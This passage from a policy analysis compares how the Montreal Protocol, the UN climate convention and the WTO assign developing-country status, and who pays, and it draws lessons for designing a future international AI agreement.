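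UNEP's index of decisions includes reclassifications for only three of the nine countries, Bahrain, Malta and Brunei. It has no such decision for South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. None was necessary, because the parties had agreed in 1993 to revise the classification when new data arrived, so the secretariat could make the change by updating its list.

South Korea's move to Article 5 status can be dated fairly closely. In November 1993 the parties described it as above the threshold, and eleven months later its delegate called it clearly eligible. Either the secretariat had already reclassified it by then, or the government was sure that the secretariat soon would. For the other four, the firm date is much later. All five appear, along with Brunei, Bahrain, Oman and Qatar, on a list of Article 5 parties as of March 2014, which the United States wrote into its own regulations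 and FindLaw's *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82* (2025) reproduces.

Some of the richest countries ever to hold developing status under an environmental treaty therefore got the grace period through routine paperwork. The parties debated general principles in 1993 and 1994 but never had to vote on whether Singapore or Kuwait should have until 2010 to stop using CFCs.

### Which of them drew on the Fund

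The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counted 147 Article 5 countries in December 2025 (EIA, 2025). TEAP reported in May 2026 that the Fund had supported 144, so three countries have apparently received no money from it.

TEAP does not name the three, but its figures reduce the possibilities. For HFCs, the protocol divides Article 5 parties into a main group and a smaller group with later deadlines. The smaller group has ten members: the six Gulf states, India, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan. TEAP's total of 144 includes only nine of them, six that had ratified the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that added HFCs to the protocol, and three that had not. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists seven of the ten as having ratified, all but Iran, Iraq and Qatar. The country missing from TEAP's total must therefore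 be one of those seven. It is not India, because TEAP budgets for India's projects.

South Korea, Singapore and the UAE are most likely the three countries that have taken no money from the Fund. South Korea and Singapore are in the main group, which is short by exactly two countries, and the UAE is the best fit for the third. If the secretariat classified the UAE using its own data in 1991, according to one paragraph of the 1993 note, the UAE was in the same position as the other two, and the parties' plea applied to it in full. This is an inference from totals, and a counting error in any of them could make it wrong.

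At least five of the six Gulf states have received support, and the missing-data exception can explain only some of these cases. It best fits Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which the secretariat had classified without any figures from their governments. They would also have had to show that they had been under the threshold all along, and the index contains no decision in which the parties made such a finding. The exception fits Bahrain less clearly. Bahrain submitted data in 1990 and later corrected them, so the secretariat had arguably misclassified it because its data were wrong rather than missing.

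The parties asked only the states first classed outside Article 5 not to apply to the Fund. Oman and Qatar were not among those states, so they did not need the exception. Qatar, despite its high income, could therefore apply on the same terms as Nepal, while the parties asked South Korea not to apply. The distinction depended on a country's CFC consumption in the early 1990s, or the secretariat's estimate of it, and not on whether the country could afford to pay.

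### Why none has graduated

Eligibility under the protocol does not depend on income, so a country cannot lose its status by growing richer. The parties do not regularly review the list, and countries have left it only at their own request.

The consumption test, which once kept South Korea and Singapore out, cannot remove anyone now either. It counts only CFCs and halons, which Article 5 parties had to stop using by 2010. HCFCs and HFCs are the only controlled substances that the protocol still allows countries to consume, and neither counts towards the 0.3-kilogram threshold. A country could therefore use more HFCs per person than any other and still be well below it.

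That leaves each government to decide for itself, and the incentives all favour keeping Article 5 status. A state that gave it up would have to meet the industrialised countries' earlier deadlines and start paying into the Fund. The five European states that gave it up already had to follow the faster schedule under EU law, but South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states have no comparable outside obligation. South Korea announced in 2019 that it would not seek developing-country treatment in future WTO negotiations, but it has not done the same under the ozone treaty.

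The later deadlines and the exemption from contributions are enough to explain why a finance ministry would keep the status. Solidarity with the Group of 77 and fear of setting a precedent for the climate talks are also plausible motives for some of these governments, but the protocol's records do not document them.

### What the status brings today

The most valuable benefit of Article 5 status is now extra time to cut the use of refrigeration and air-conditioning gases, which matter a great deal in hot countries. Under the HCFC schedule, Article 5 parties had to cut consumption by 67.5 per cent from their 2009–2010 average by January 2025, and must reach 97.5 per cent by 2030. Brunei had cut its consumption by 61.8 per cent by 2022 and expected to meet the 2025 target, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Brunei on track to Montreal Protocol pledge* (2022).

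The wealthy states are on two schedules for HFCs. South Korea, Singapore and Brunei had to freeze consumption in 2024 and must make a first cut of 10 per cent by 2029. The Gulf states have until 2028 for the freeze and 2032 for the first cut. Their baseline includes their average HFC consumption from 2024 to 2026, so their consumption through this December helps determine their allowance for the following two decades.

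These dates bind only countries that have ratified the Kigali Amendment. Singapore ratified it in 2022 and South Korea in 2023. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and the UAE followed in 2024, and Saudi Arabia and Brunei in September 2025. Qatar had not ratified it by the end of October 2025, so although it had Article 5 status, it did not yet have the HFC obligations that this status would delay.

The exemption from contributions has also grown in value. Only parties outside Article 5 must pay into the Fund, in proportion to their share of the United Nations budget and up to 22 per cent each. The parties approved $525.6 million for 2024 to 2026, not counting money carried over from earlier years. At their 1993 shares, the seven of the original nine states still in the group would owe about $14 million of that. At today's shares they would almost certainly owe more, because South Korea's economy has grown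 much faster than the world's since 1993.

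## The climate convention's fixed lists of countries

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 names the states with extra duties in two annexes, and every other party has only the general duties. It uses no consumption threshold or income test. A country has to qualify for lighter treatment under the Montreal Protocol, whereas under the climate convention it gets lighter treatment unless an annex lists it. An unlisted state that has grown rich since 1992 can therefore keep its status without doing anything.

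Annex I began with 35 states and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The states were the OECD's 24 members at the time and 11 former communist economies, such as Russia, Hungary and Estonia. Annex II contained only the OECD members and the Community. After several amendments, the lists published by the United Nations (1992) have 42 states in Annex I and 23 in Annex II, with the European Union in both. More than 150 parties are in neither annex, and diplomats call them non-Annex I parties.

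### The duties attached to each list

Article 4 of the convention (United Nations, 1992) requires every party to count its greenhouse gas emissions, run a programme to limit them, prepare for the effects of climate change and report on its progress. Annex I parties must also adopt policies that limit their emissions "with the aim of" returning them to 1990 levels, a goal that fell short of a binding cap. The convention gave the former communist states some flexibility, including over the base year, which mattered because their industries were collapsing.

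Only Annex II countries have a duty to pay. They must cover the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports and the agreed extra cost of those countries' climate measures. They must also help the most vulnerable countries adapt and promote the transfer of technology. As in the ozone treaty, how far developing countries carry out their duties depends on this help.

Neither annex lists the countries that should receive the money. The convention refers to "developing country Parties" throughout but never defines them, and in practice governments have mostly taken the phrase to mean everyone outside Annex I. Within that group, the least developed countries, which the United Nations lists, have extra leeway. The convention also asks for special consideration for nine other kinds of country, including small islands, landlocked states and economies that depend on fossil fuel income. A wealthy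 oil exporter can therefore claim special consideration under the same paragraph as a low-lying atoll. The convention defines none of the nine categories, so a state declares that it belongs to one and the others tacitly accept it, as *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) points out.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for the parties in Annex I and none for other states. The Annex I parties agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, and a new list, Annex B, gave each of them a target. The European Community accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7, and Canada and Japan 6. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand had to keep their emissions from rising above 1990 levels, while Norway, Australia and Iceland could raise theirs by 1, 8 and 10 per cent. A state that had emitted 100 million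 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a 6 per cent cut could emit 470 million tonnes over the five years, an average of 94 million a year.

Iceland won a further concession because a single new factory can greatly increase the emissions of a very small economy. From 2001, a state that had produced less than 0.05 per cent of Annex I emissions in 1990 could exclude emissions from large new industrial projects from its total, up to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Canada and Germany had asked whether this would draw industry to Iceland. Only Iceland and Monaco told the secretariat they meant to use the exemption. A small country with one very large data centre could make Iceland's argument about an AI agreement, and its neighbours could object that an exemption would draw industry there.

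### How a state can change lists

Any party can propose an amendment to the annexes, according to the UNFCCC's *Proposals to amend the lists in annexes I and II*. The secretariat must circulate the proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must then try to reach consensus, and if they fail, three-quarters of those voting can adopt the change. It takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, except for those that object in writing. If the parties voted to add Singapore to Annex I, for example, Singapore could avoid the new duties by objecting in writing.

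A state outside Annex I can also take on the Annex I duties on emissions without anyone's agreement. Under Article 4.2(g), it may notify the Secretary-General at any time that it intends to be bound by them. The notification doesn't change the list or create a duty to pay.

The drafters expected the lists to need correcting. Article 4.2(f) required the parties to review "available information" by the end of 1998 and consider amending both annexes. Any change needed "the approval of the Party concerned", so no state could be moved against its will. This was the convention's only scheduled check on whether the right states were on the lists.

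### What became of the 1998 review

The parties carried out the review a year early, at Kyoto in December 1997. They removed Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, from Annex I and added Croatia, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Slovakia and Slovenia. UNFCCC's *Amendments to the List in Annex I* (1997) notes that all the states concerned had approved. The following September, the secretariat reported in UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998) that no other party had asked to join either annex.

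When the parties met in Buenos Aires in November 1998, the only country left to discuss was Turkey, which wanted to leave the lists. They postponed that question to 1999, and the deadline for reviewing the lists passed. The parties had complied with the article, but they never examined the whole membership against a common standard, and the convention sets no date for another review. It does require repeated reviews of whether the Annex I duties are strong enough. According to the UNFCCC (1998) report of the meeting, the 1998 review of those duties ended without a conclusion after the Group of 77 and China, the European Community, Australia and the United States each backed a different draft.

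A dispute over the agenda in Buenos Aires helps to explain why so few states volunteered. A developing country that did so would have taken on new duties and annoyed its allies. Argentina, the host, wanted to discuss voluntary commitments by developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–13 November 1998* (1998) records that Indonesia opposed this on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, and that Iran and the United Arab Emirates warned it could lead to imposed commitments. China said that voluntary commitments would create a new category of parties and could destroy the group's unity. Australia, Japan and the United States wanted the discussion, and the American delegate listed practical questions, such as how to set a newcomer's base year and target. With no consensus, delegates dropped the item from the agenda.

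### The states that moved, and what they wanted

The six states added in 1997 left little record of their reasons. The Czech Republic and Slovakia inherited Czechoslovakia's place. Croatia and Slovenia had been part of Yugoslavia, which was never in Annex I, and they received the same flexibility as other former communist economies. Croatia kept its developing-country status under the ozone treaty until 2013, so for 15 years it was in the industrialised group for climate change and the developing group for ozone.

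Turkey had been in the OECD since 1961, so the 1992 negotiators put it in both annexes. Turkey objected that this didn't match its economic circumstances and refused to join the convention. In 1997, when the parties were about to give Annex I members binding targets, Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting Turkey from both lists. The European Union and Australia wanted Turkey to accept some kind of commitment first, and other delegations worried about the precedent.

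After three years of deadlock, Turkey scaled back its request in 2000. Its environment minister proposed that it leave Annex II but stay in Annex I, with a footnote entitling it to favourable conditions, according to UNFCCC's *Proposal to amend the lists in Annexes I and II* (2001). The parties removed Turkey from Annex II in November 2001 but did not add the footnote. UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the Convention* (2001) instead invited them "to recognize the special circumstances of Turkey", without specifying what that recognition entailed.

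The vagueness suited Turkey. It joined the convention in 2004 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, but had no emissions target because it had not been a party to the convention when the others negotiated theirs. It received international money for its first report under the convention. It later asked for wider access to climate finance, and kept asking to leave Annex I well after 2015.

Malta and Cyprus asked to join Annex I because they had joined the European Union. In UNFCCC's *Proposal from Malta to amend Annex I to the Convention* (2009), Malta's minister wrote that it wanted "the same legal footing" as other members. The amendment took effect in 2010. Cyprus was earning credits from emission-cutting projects that the Kyoto Protocol allowed only in non-Annex I countries. According to UNFCCC's *Proposal from Cyprus and the European Union to amend Annex I* (2011), Cyprus asked that its amendment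 not take effect until January 2013, so that it would still get credits for cuts made before then. The two countries did not join Annex II, so they did not take on its obligation to pay.

Kazakhstan proposed adding itself to Annex I in 1999. The parties could not agree, so in 2000 Kazakhstan gave notice under Article 4.2(g) instead. One likely attraction was trade in emission allowances. Emissions across the former Soviet Union had fallen steeply after 1990, so a target based on that year could leave a country with allowances to sell. Sabonis-Helf found that Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan all stood to benefit from Kyoto's flexible mechanisms, which included this trade. Other parties had reason to hesitate, because buyers of surplus allowances could emit more without anyone else having cut emissions.

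When Kazakhstan joined the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, it became an Annex I party for the protocol's purposes but stayed outside Annex I under the convention. It had no emissions target for 2008 to 2012, and its target for 2013 to 2020 was part of the Doha Amendment, which it never ratified. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Environment and Water Resources blamed a rule in the amendment that in effect stopped states from receiving allowances above their recent emissions.

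In 2019 the protocol's enforcement body declared Kazakhstan non-compliant because it had not set up a registry for its allowances and had left required data out of its reports. The body closed the case four years later. UNFCCC's *Decision on the questions of implementation with respect to Kazakhstan* (2023) explains that the country had never accepted the Doha Amendment and so was not bound by it. Kazakhstan had volunteered for the stricter group's duties more than two decades earlier but had never had a binding target.

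### Why South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states stayed put

Annex I recorded the OECD's membership in 1992 and did not change when the OECD grew. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996. During the dispute over Turkey in 1997, the European Union demanded that all OECD members accept commitments under the new protocol. South Korea replied that its status as a non-Annex I party was different from Turkey's. Mexico, according to *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, rejected any link between belonging to an organisation and having duties under the convention. Both countries were legally right, since no rule in the convention adds a state to Annex I when it joins the OECD. When South Korea joined, it accepted an implicit obligation to do more about its emissions but kept its formal non-Annex I status.

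Singapore and the Gulf states have never belonged to the OECD, though they were already known to be wealthy in 1992. Saudi Arabia's income per person was then about double Turkey's, yet the original lists would have required Turkey to help pay for Saudi Arabia's climate measures. The lists still match countries' circumstances poorly. The table gives approximate figures, with income rounded to the nearest $5,000.

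| State | Annexes | GDP per person, 2024 | CO₂ per person, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | None | $90,000 | 9 tonnes |
| Qatar | None | $75,000 | 40 tonnes |
| United Arab Emirates | None | $50,000 | 20 tonnes |
| South Korea | None | $35,000 | 11 tonnes |
| Mexico | None | $15,000 | 4 tonnes |
| United States | I and II | $85,000 | 14 tonnes |
| Greece | I and II | $25,000 | 5 tonnes |
| Bulgaria | I | $15,000 | 5 tonnes |
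| Turkey | I | $15,000 | 5 tonnes |
| Ukraine | I | $5,000 | 4 tonnes |

Greece has a duty to finance developing countries' climate measures, but Singapore, whose income per person is more than three times as high, does not. Mexico's income per person is similar to Turkey's and Bulgaria's, so an income test that moved South Korea and Qatar into Annex I might not move Mexico.

### Self-set targets under the Paris Agreement

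The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the words "developed" and "developing" but does not list the countries in either group. Each party sets its own emissions target, which should reflect its responsibilities and capabilities "in the light of different national circumstances". Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute cuts across their whole economies. "Should" is weaker than "shall", and each government decides for itself whether the sentence applies to it.

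The parties had been moving away from fixed lists for years before 2015. China, India and other developing countries made voluntary pledges in Copenhagen in 2009, and two years later in Durban the parties agreed to negotiate an accord "applicable to all". *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* traces the change back further, to Turkey's special circumstances, Iceland's exemption and Kyoto's separate targets. It argues that once Denmark and Iceland had different targets, it was hard to justify identical duties for Singapore and Botswana. This is a persuasive account of how negotiators got used to treating countries individually, but it explains less about why the lists lost their influence in 2015. That probably had more to do with China's emissions and the United States' refusal to accept targets that China did not share.

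Because countries set their own targets, South Korea could promise a deep cut without accepting developed-country status. Finance is harder to handle this way, because a fund needs identified contributors. Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide finance to developing ones, while Article 9.2 only encourages other parties to contribute. The states that accept the duty are essentially those listed in Annex II, so the 1992 list still determines who has to pay.

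### The dispute over who pays

In 2009 developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Before the parties met in Baku in November 2024 to set a new target, the European Union, the United States and other donors argued that rich or high-emitting developing states, especially China and the Gulf states, should contribute too. Switzerland and Canada proposed income and emissions criteria for identifying these contributors. This was one of several proposals to graduate countries by formula.

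The parties rejected any such test. They set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and called more widely for $1.3 trillion from all sources. They encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily and affirmed that doing so would not affect any party's status as a developing country or a recipient. China can therefore have its contributions recognised without conceding that it owes them. South Korea and the wealthier developing states made a similar bargain under the ozone treaty in 1994, when they gave up a claim to money and kept their status.

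A shorter list leaves each country on it with a larger share of the goal. The 23 states in Annex II have about 970 million people, so $300 billion a year is roughly $310 per person. Without the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, it is about $480. The cost to taxpayers would be lower, because the goal also counts development-bank lending and private investment that public money brings in. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called $300 billion insufficient for their needs when the next conference opened in Belém, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

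Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions, reported that the Belém conference set up a two-year work programme on climate finance that covers Article 9.1 and called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. At the preparatory talks in June 2026, finance was again among the greatest sources of tension between developed and developing countries, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026).

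The latest conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without its planned political declaration. Writing for Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. European delegates would probably dispute that account. The parties adopted a decision on the finance work programme but could not agree on guidance to the Global Environment Facility, one of the convention's main funds. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the Adaptation Fund will now serve only the Paris Agreement and that developing countries will keep their majority on its board. None of these reported outcomes requires any additional state to pay.

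### The argument over fixed lists

Because the convention listed countries by name, each government could see in 1992 exactly what it was signing, and nobody has since had to argue about how to measure a country's income. A list is also hard to manipulate. South Korea and Singapore could become eligible for the ozone treaty's grace period by cutting their use of CFCs, but a country cannot get off Annex I by changing its emissions.

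Supporters also appeal to history. The convention's preamble notes that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. If climate duties resemble a debt, developed countries still owe it even when other countries become rich. In Buenos Aires, China's delegate contrasted the "survival emissions" of developing countries with the "luxury emissions" of developed ones. On that view, adding countries to the list mainly helps the earlier polluters shift part of their responsibility to others.

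The argument from past emissions supports a fixed list, but not this particular one. The drafters chose countries by membership of the OECD and the former Soviet bloc, not by how much they had emitted. Responsibility also keeps accumulating, so a list justified by past emissions would have to be redrawn over time. In 1998, Russia's delegate warned that developing countries' emissions would exceed those of Annex I within 15 years, and they did so several years before that period ended.

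The list also reduced participation in the regime. In 1997 the US Senate voted unanimously against any agreement that bound Annex I states without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, and the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Canada, Japan and Russia later refused targets for its second period, partly because the United States was absent and partly because China, India and Brazil accounted for a growing share of global emissions. Both problems arose because countries that were not on the list could choose to stay off it.

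The procedures for changing lists were part of the problem. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, examined the attempts of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Turkey to change category and found burdensome procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity. Depledge argued for making Annex B easier to amend so that new states could take on targets. That would have helped Kazakhstan, which wanted to change category, but would not have addressed Qatar's unwillingness to do so.

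An AI agreement with a list of countries could require a review every two or three years and let a large majority change a state's listing without its consent. Few governments would sign a treaty that let others increase their duties this way, and those expecting to build large data centres soon would have the most reason to refuse. Negotiators could avoid this problem by listing such states from the start, but they would have to predict which countries will build the data centres.

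## Self-designation at the World Trade Organization

A country becomes a developing member of the WTO by declaring itself one. This practice, *self-designation*, spares negotiators from drawing up a list or predicting how countries will change. No WTO agreement defines a developing country, and the legal scholar Cui notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, didn't either. The members that call themselves developing include Singapore, Qatar and South Korea.

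Developing-country status entitles WTO members to *special and differential treatment*, the WTO's name for provisions that give developing members more time, more flexibility or help. South Centre's *Why the US Proposal (WT/GC/W/764) Will Affect All Developing Countries* (2019) counts 148 such provisions. Many are only requests that rich members do their best to help, but some are worth a lot of money. The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics* gives the example of farm subsidies, which a developed member must cap at 5 per cent of the value of production and a developing one at 10 per cent. On crops worth $10 billion a year, the difference is $500 million.

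### How other members can contest a claim

According to the WTO, members can challenge another member's decision to use a provision meant for developing countries. Such a challenge applies only to that provision and doesn't affect the member's status as a developing country. In 1997, for example, the United States brought a case against India's import restrictions. India defended them under a GATT article that lets developing countries limit imports when they are short of foreign currency. After consulting the International Monetary Fund, the panel ruled in 1999 that India had enough reserves. India had to lift the restrictions, but it remained a developing member and could use the same article in a future crisis.

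That article has its own description of who may use it, namely economies with low standards of living in the early stages of development. A few other provisions, including some in the subsidies agreement, have numerical cut-offs. Rich countries that offer lower tariffs to developing countries choose which ones receive them. Self-designation therefore gives a member access to most, but not all, of the special treatment in the agreements.

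### Least-developed countries and new members

The WTO uses the United Nations' list of least-developed countries, so a member cannot declare itself one. The list is based on income, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks. Countries on it get the most generous terms, such as not having to apply most of the WTO's intellectual property rules until 2034. Few governments object to these terms, partly because these countries are poor and trade little, and partly because an outside body decides which countries qualify.

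Countries that joined after 1995 could still call themselves developing, but they had to negotiate their terms of entry with the existing members. When China joined in 2001, it wanted the 10 per cent cap on farm subsidies, but the existing members refused and the two sides settled on 8.5 per cent. *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (Raja, 2019) reproduces a paper in which China, India, South Africa and Venezuela complain that newcomers made much larger commitments than founders. By their figures, the original members' average tariff rate on non-agricultural goods was three times that of the newcomers.

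An AI agreement could also let founding members classify themselves and require later members to negotiate their status. That would reward countries for joining early, but a rich founding member that classified itself as developing could keep its lighter duties indefinitely.

### The American proposal of 2019

In January 2019, the United States argued that self-designation had left the full rules applying to only a few members. In February, it proposed a draft decision that would deny special treatment in current and future negotiations to any member that met any one of four criteria. The revised version, *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019), would disqualify members of the OECD and countries that have begun to join it, members of the G20, countries that the World Bank has classed as high-income for three years running, and countries with at least 0.5 per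 cent of world goods trade for three years running. The draft would not affect benefits under existing agreements.

South Centre's *Which WTO Members Are Covered* (2019) identified the members that the February text would affect, before that text included the three-year condition. The table uses its data but adds Saudi Arabia and Saint Kitts and Nevis to the high-income group, because both were high-income economies.

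| Criterion | Developing members it would have caught in early 2019 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OECD member or joining | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey | 7 |
| G20 member | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey | 10 |
| High income | The six Gulf states, Antigua and Barbuda, Argentina, Barbados, Brunei, Chile, Hong Kong, Israel, Macao, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Seychelles, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay | 22 |
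| At least 0.5% of world goods trade | Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam | 16 |

The South Centre lists 34 members as meeting at least one of the four criteria, roughly a third of those that call themselves developing, although its heading gives the number as 36. The list wrongly includes the Philippines, whose 0.45 per cent share of world trade was too small to qualify.

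South Korea was the only developing member that met all four criteria. India met two, because it belonged to the G20 and had 2.1 per cent of world trade, although the World Bank classed it as lower-middle income. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam met only the trade criterion. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people and hardly any trade, met only the income criterion. The United States' proposal included tests of wealth and economic weight, so it would have excluded very small rich countries as well as very large poor ones. A rule for AI that disqualified a country for either high income or a large total number of chips would probably do the same.

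The three-year condition would have protected countries that crossed a threshold only briefly. Argentina, for example, was high-income in the World Bank's 2018 classification but not in 2019's, although the condition would not have helped it because it was in the G20. The draft had no rule on whether a country would regain special treatment if its income or trade later fell.

### The case for letting countries decide

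China, India, South Africa and Venezuela argued in their paper that development should be measured per person. In 2017, output per person was $59,531 in the United States and less than $10,000 in China, India, South Africa and Brazil. This is a good objection to disqualifying India for its share of trade. But it also undermines the case for self-designation, because Singapore and Qatar would not qualify as developing under any per-person income test, and the four governments wanted them to keep the right to choose their own status.

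The four governments also denied that rich countries had followed all the rules. They pointed to a 1955 waiver that let the United States restrict farm imports for almost 40 years, and to textile quotas that lasted 43 years. They added that developed members still held more than 90 per cent of the allowances for the farm subsidies that distort trade most. Raja's text calls this "reversed" special treatment. The history is a fair answer to the American complaint that only rich countries carry the full burden, but it does not show that every self-designated developing country needs more time.

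The South Centre objected to each criterion. It argued that the G20 is not a trade body, that high income does not always mean a diversified economy, and that a large share of trade may simply reflect a large population. Its argument about countries below the thresholds was more persuasive. The draft allowed negotiators to exclude more members in talks on particular sectors. Burkina Faso and Benin each had more than 3 per cent of world cotton exports, so a test based on cotton could have excluded two very poor countries. Small delegations would also have had to prove their need for each provision separately, instead of negotiating as a group.

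African governments rejected the American approach before the draft decision appeared. *WTO Reform*, a Commonwealth publication, quotes their statement of 4 February 2019, which called graduation proposals "divisive and unlikely to yield results". India's ambassador later presented a statement with 52 signatories opposing the plan. Only four of them met the American criteria, according to Third World Economics, but he warned that the United States might add conditions that applied to the others. That risk helps to explain why poor countries defended a rule that also benefited much richer ones.

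The WTO normally decides by consensus, so India or China alone could have stopped the proposal. It was still on the agenda in December 2020, when *Statement by India* (Permanent Mission of India, 2020) repeated that special treatment was a right embedded in the treaties.

### Who gave up special treatment

The United States had more success with individual governments. Brazil made a deal during President Jair Bolsonaro's visit to Washington in March 2019. It agreed to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, and President Donald Trump supported its bid to join the OECD. IISD's *WTO Debate on Future of “Differentiation” Highlights Challenges in Upcoming Negotiating Agenda* had noted that Brazil was starting that bid as the American draft appeared. The OECD opened membership talks with Brazil in January 2022.

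In July 2019, Trump gave his trade representative 90 days to make substantial progress on changing the WTO's approach. If that failed, the representative was to stop treating members as developing if he judged that they claimed the status improperly, publish a list of them, and oppose their joining the OECD. The White House's *Reforming Developing-Country Status in the World Trade Organization* named Brunei, Hong Kong, Kuwait, Macao, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as among the world's ten richest economies per person. It also named Mexico, South Korea and Turkey as members of both the OECD and the G20, and criticised China at length. Third World Network reported that in October the American ambassador told other members to expect the list on the 24th.

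Singapore said in 2019 that it would not seek special treatment in current or future talks. On 25 October, the day after the American deadline, South Korea made a similar announcement about future talks. T20 Italy (2021), a network of research institutes that advised the G20, also counted Taiwan among those that had given up future benefits.

In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced at the United Nations that China, too, would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese officials stressed that the country was still a developing country and would keep its existing rights.

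None of the five gave up developing-country status. They promised not to ask for more time or lighter obligations in new agreements, but they kept what the old ones gave them. China still has its 8.5 per cent cap on farm subsidies, for example, and South Korea its 10 per cent. They can also still call themselves developing in other organisations, where the benefits may be larger. Because the WTO has no graduation procedure, a later government could try to claim special treatment again, though its trading partners would remind it of the promise.

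An AI agreement could allow the same compromise, in which a rich state might keep the title of developing country but accept the full limits on training. This would spare it a quarrel with its allies. The agreement would need to make the state's promise binding, because a government that broke it by starting a large training run could do more harm than one that raised a tariff.

### Why South Korea agreed

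The timing of South Korea's announcement suggests that American pressure influenced the decision. South Korea met all four of the 2019 criteria, so it was almost certain to be on any list of improper claims. The United States was also considering tariffs on imported cars, one of South Korea's main exports, and the South Korean government had good reason to avoid another dispute. The threat about OECD membership was irrelevant, because South Korea was already a member.

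South Korea also gave up very little by making the promise. It had already told the OECD when it joined that it would claim developing-country treatment only in agriculture and climate policy. At the WTO, that meant only farming, where it had high tariffs and a politically powerful lobby. The finance minister, Hong Nam-ki, said that existing farm tariffs and subsidies would stay in place until members completed a new agreement, and that the government would protect sensitive products such as rice. Farmers' groups still protested because they feared that South Korea would eventually have to make the deeper cuts expected of a rich country.

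Those cuts have not happened so far because the WTO has not concluded a new agreement on farm tariffs and subsidies. South Korea ended a dispute with its main military ally by making a concession that has had no effect in seven years. It made a similar choice under the ozone treaty in 1994, when it gave up funding it was unlikely to receive but kept its later deadlines. The two cases suggest that a wealthy state will give up a benefit when it expects to lose little, and that neither pressure nor embarrassment has yet persuaded South Korea to give up developing-country status itself.

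Brazil's reward was clearer because Trump could give or withhold the American support it wanted for its OECD application. China had no such application and no obvious reward. Its leaders presented the decision as support for the trading system while the United States was raising tariffs. The decision also removed a long-standing American complaint, and China gave up little immediately by making it.

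### Sorting duties instead of countries

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017, found a way to give developing members more time without arguing about who they are. It aims to make customs procedures faster and simpler, through measures such as publishing import rules and letting traders file documents before their goods arrive. Developed members had to apply all of it from the start. Each developing or least-developed member went through the agreement's provisions and put each one in a category:

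- Category A is for provisions that a developing member applies as soon as the agreement takes effect. Least-developed countries had an extra year.
- Category B is for provisions that need only more time. The member sets the date itself.
- Category C is for provisions that need both time and outside help, such as training or computer systems. The member sets a date and says what help it needs.

Suppose a country already publishes its customs rules, needs three years to train staff to inspect goods by risk, and cannot afford an electronic system for all its border agencies. It could put the provisions on these three measures in categories A, B and C respectively. A richer developing country might put all three in A. Both would keep the same formal status, but the richer one would have no grace period.

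Members must notify the WTO of their choices and dates, which become binding. A developing country that expects to miss a date can ask for more time, and the first extension is automatic if it is for 18 months or less. If promised help does not arrive, a country can report that it still lacks the capacity to apply a category C provision, and a group of experts examines the case. Least-developed countries have longer deadlines at each stage and more protection from legal disputes.

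Members finished a review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement on 4 December 2026. By then they had put 89.6 per cent of all commitments into effect, up from 71.6 per cent at the end of 2021, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026). The rate for least-developed countries rose from 34.2 to 72.3 per cent. Twenty-three members had put 159 measures into effect ahead of schedule, and 13 had carried out 41 category C measures with their own money.

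These figures come from governments' own notifications, so they do not prove that every border post has changed its practice. But they suggest that some countries chose not to wait, even though they were free to. The hardest measures remain behind schedule, especially single electronic portals for trade documents and cooperation between border agencies. Funding is also uncertain. In October, several groups of developing countries expressed concern about the future of the facility that helps them find support, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026).

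Customs reform is an easy case for this approach, because a country that speeds up its own ports benefits even if nobody else does. The same is partly true of some duties in an AI agreement, such as training inspectors or setting up a register of chips. A government that wanted to attract data centres would have less reason to hurry, since lax rules might bring in business. Letting each country choose its own date for a limit on training runs would be riskier, because the countries most eager to exceed the limit would pick the latest dates. An AI agreement could use the three categories for administrative duties and set a single date for the limit on training runs.

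### The dispute in 2026

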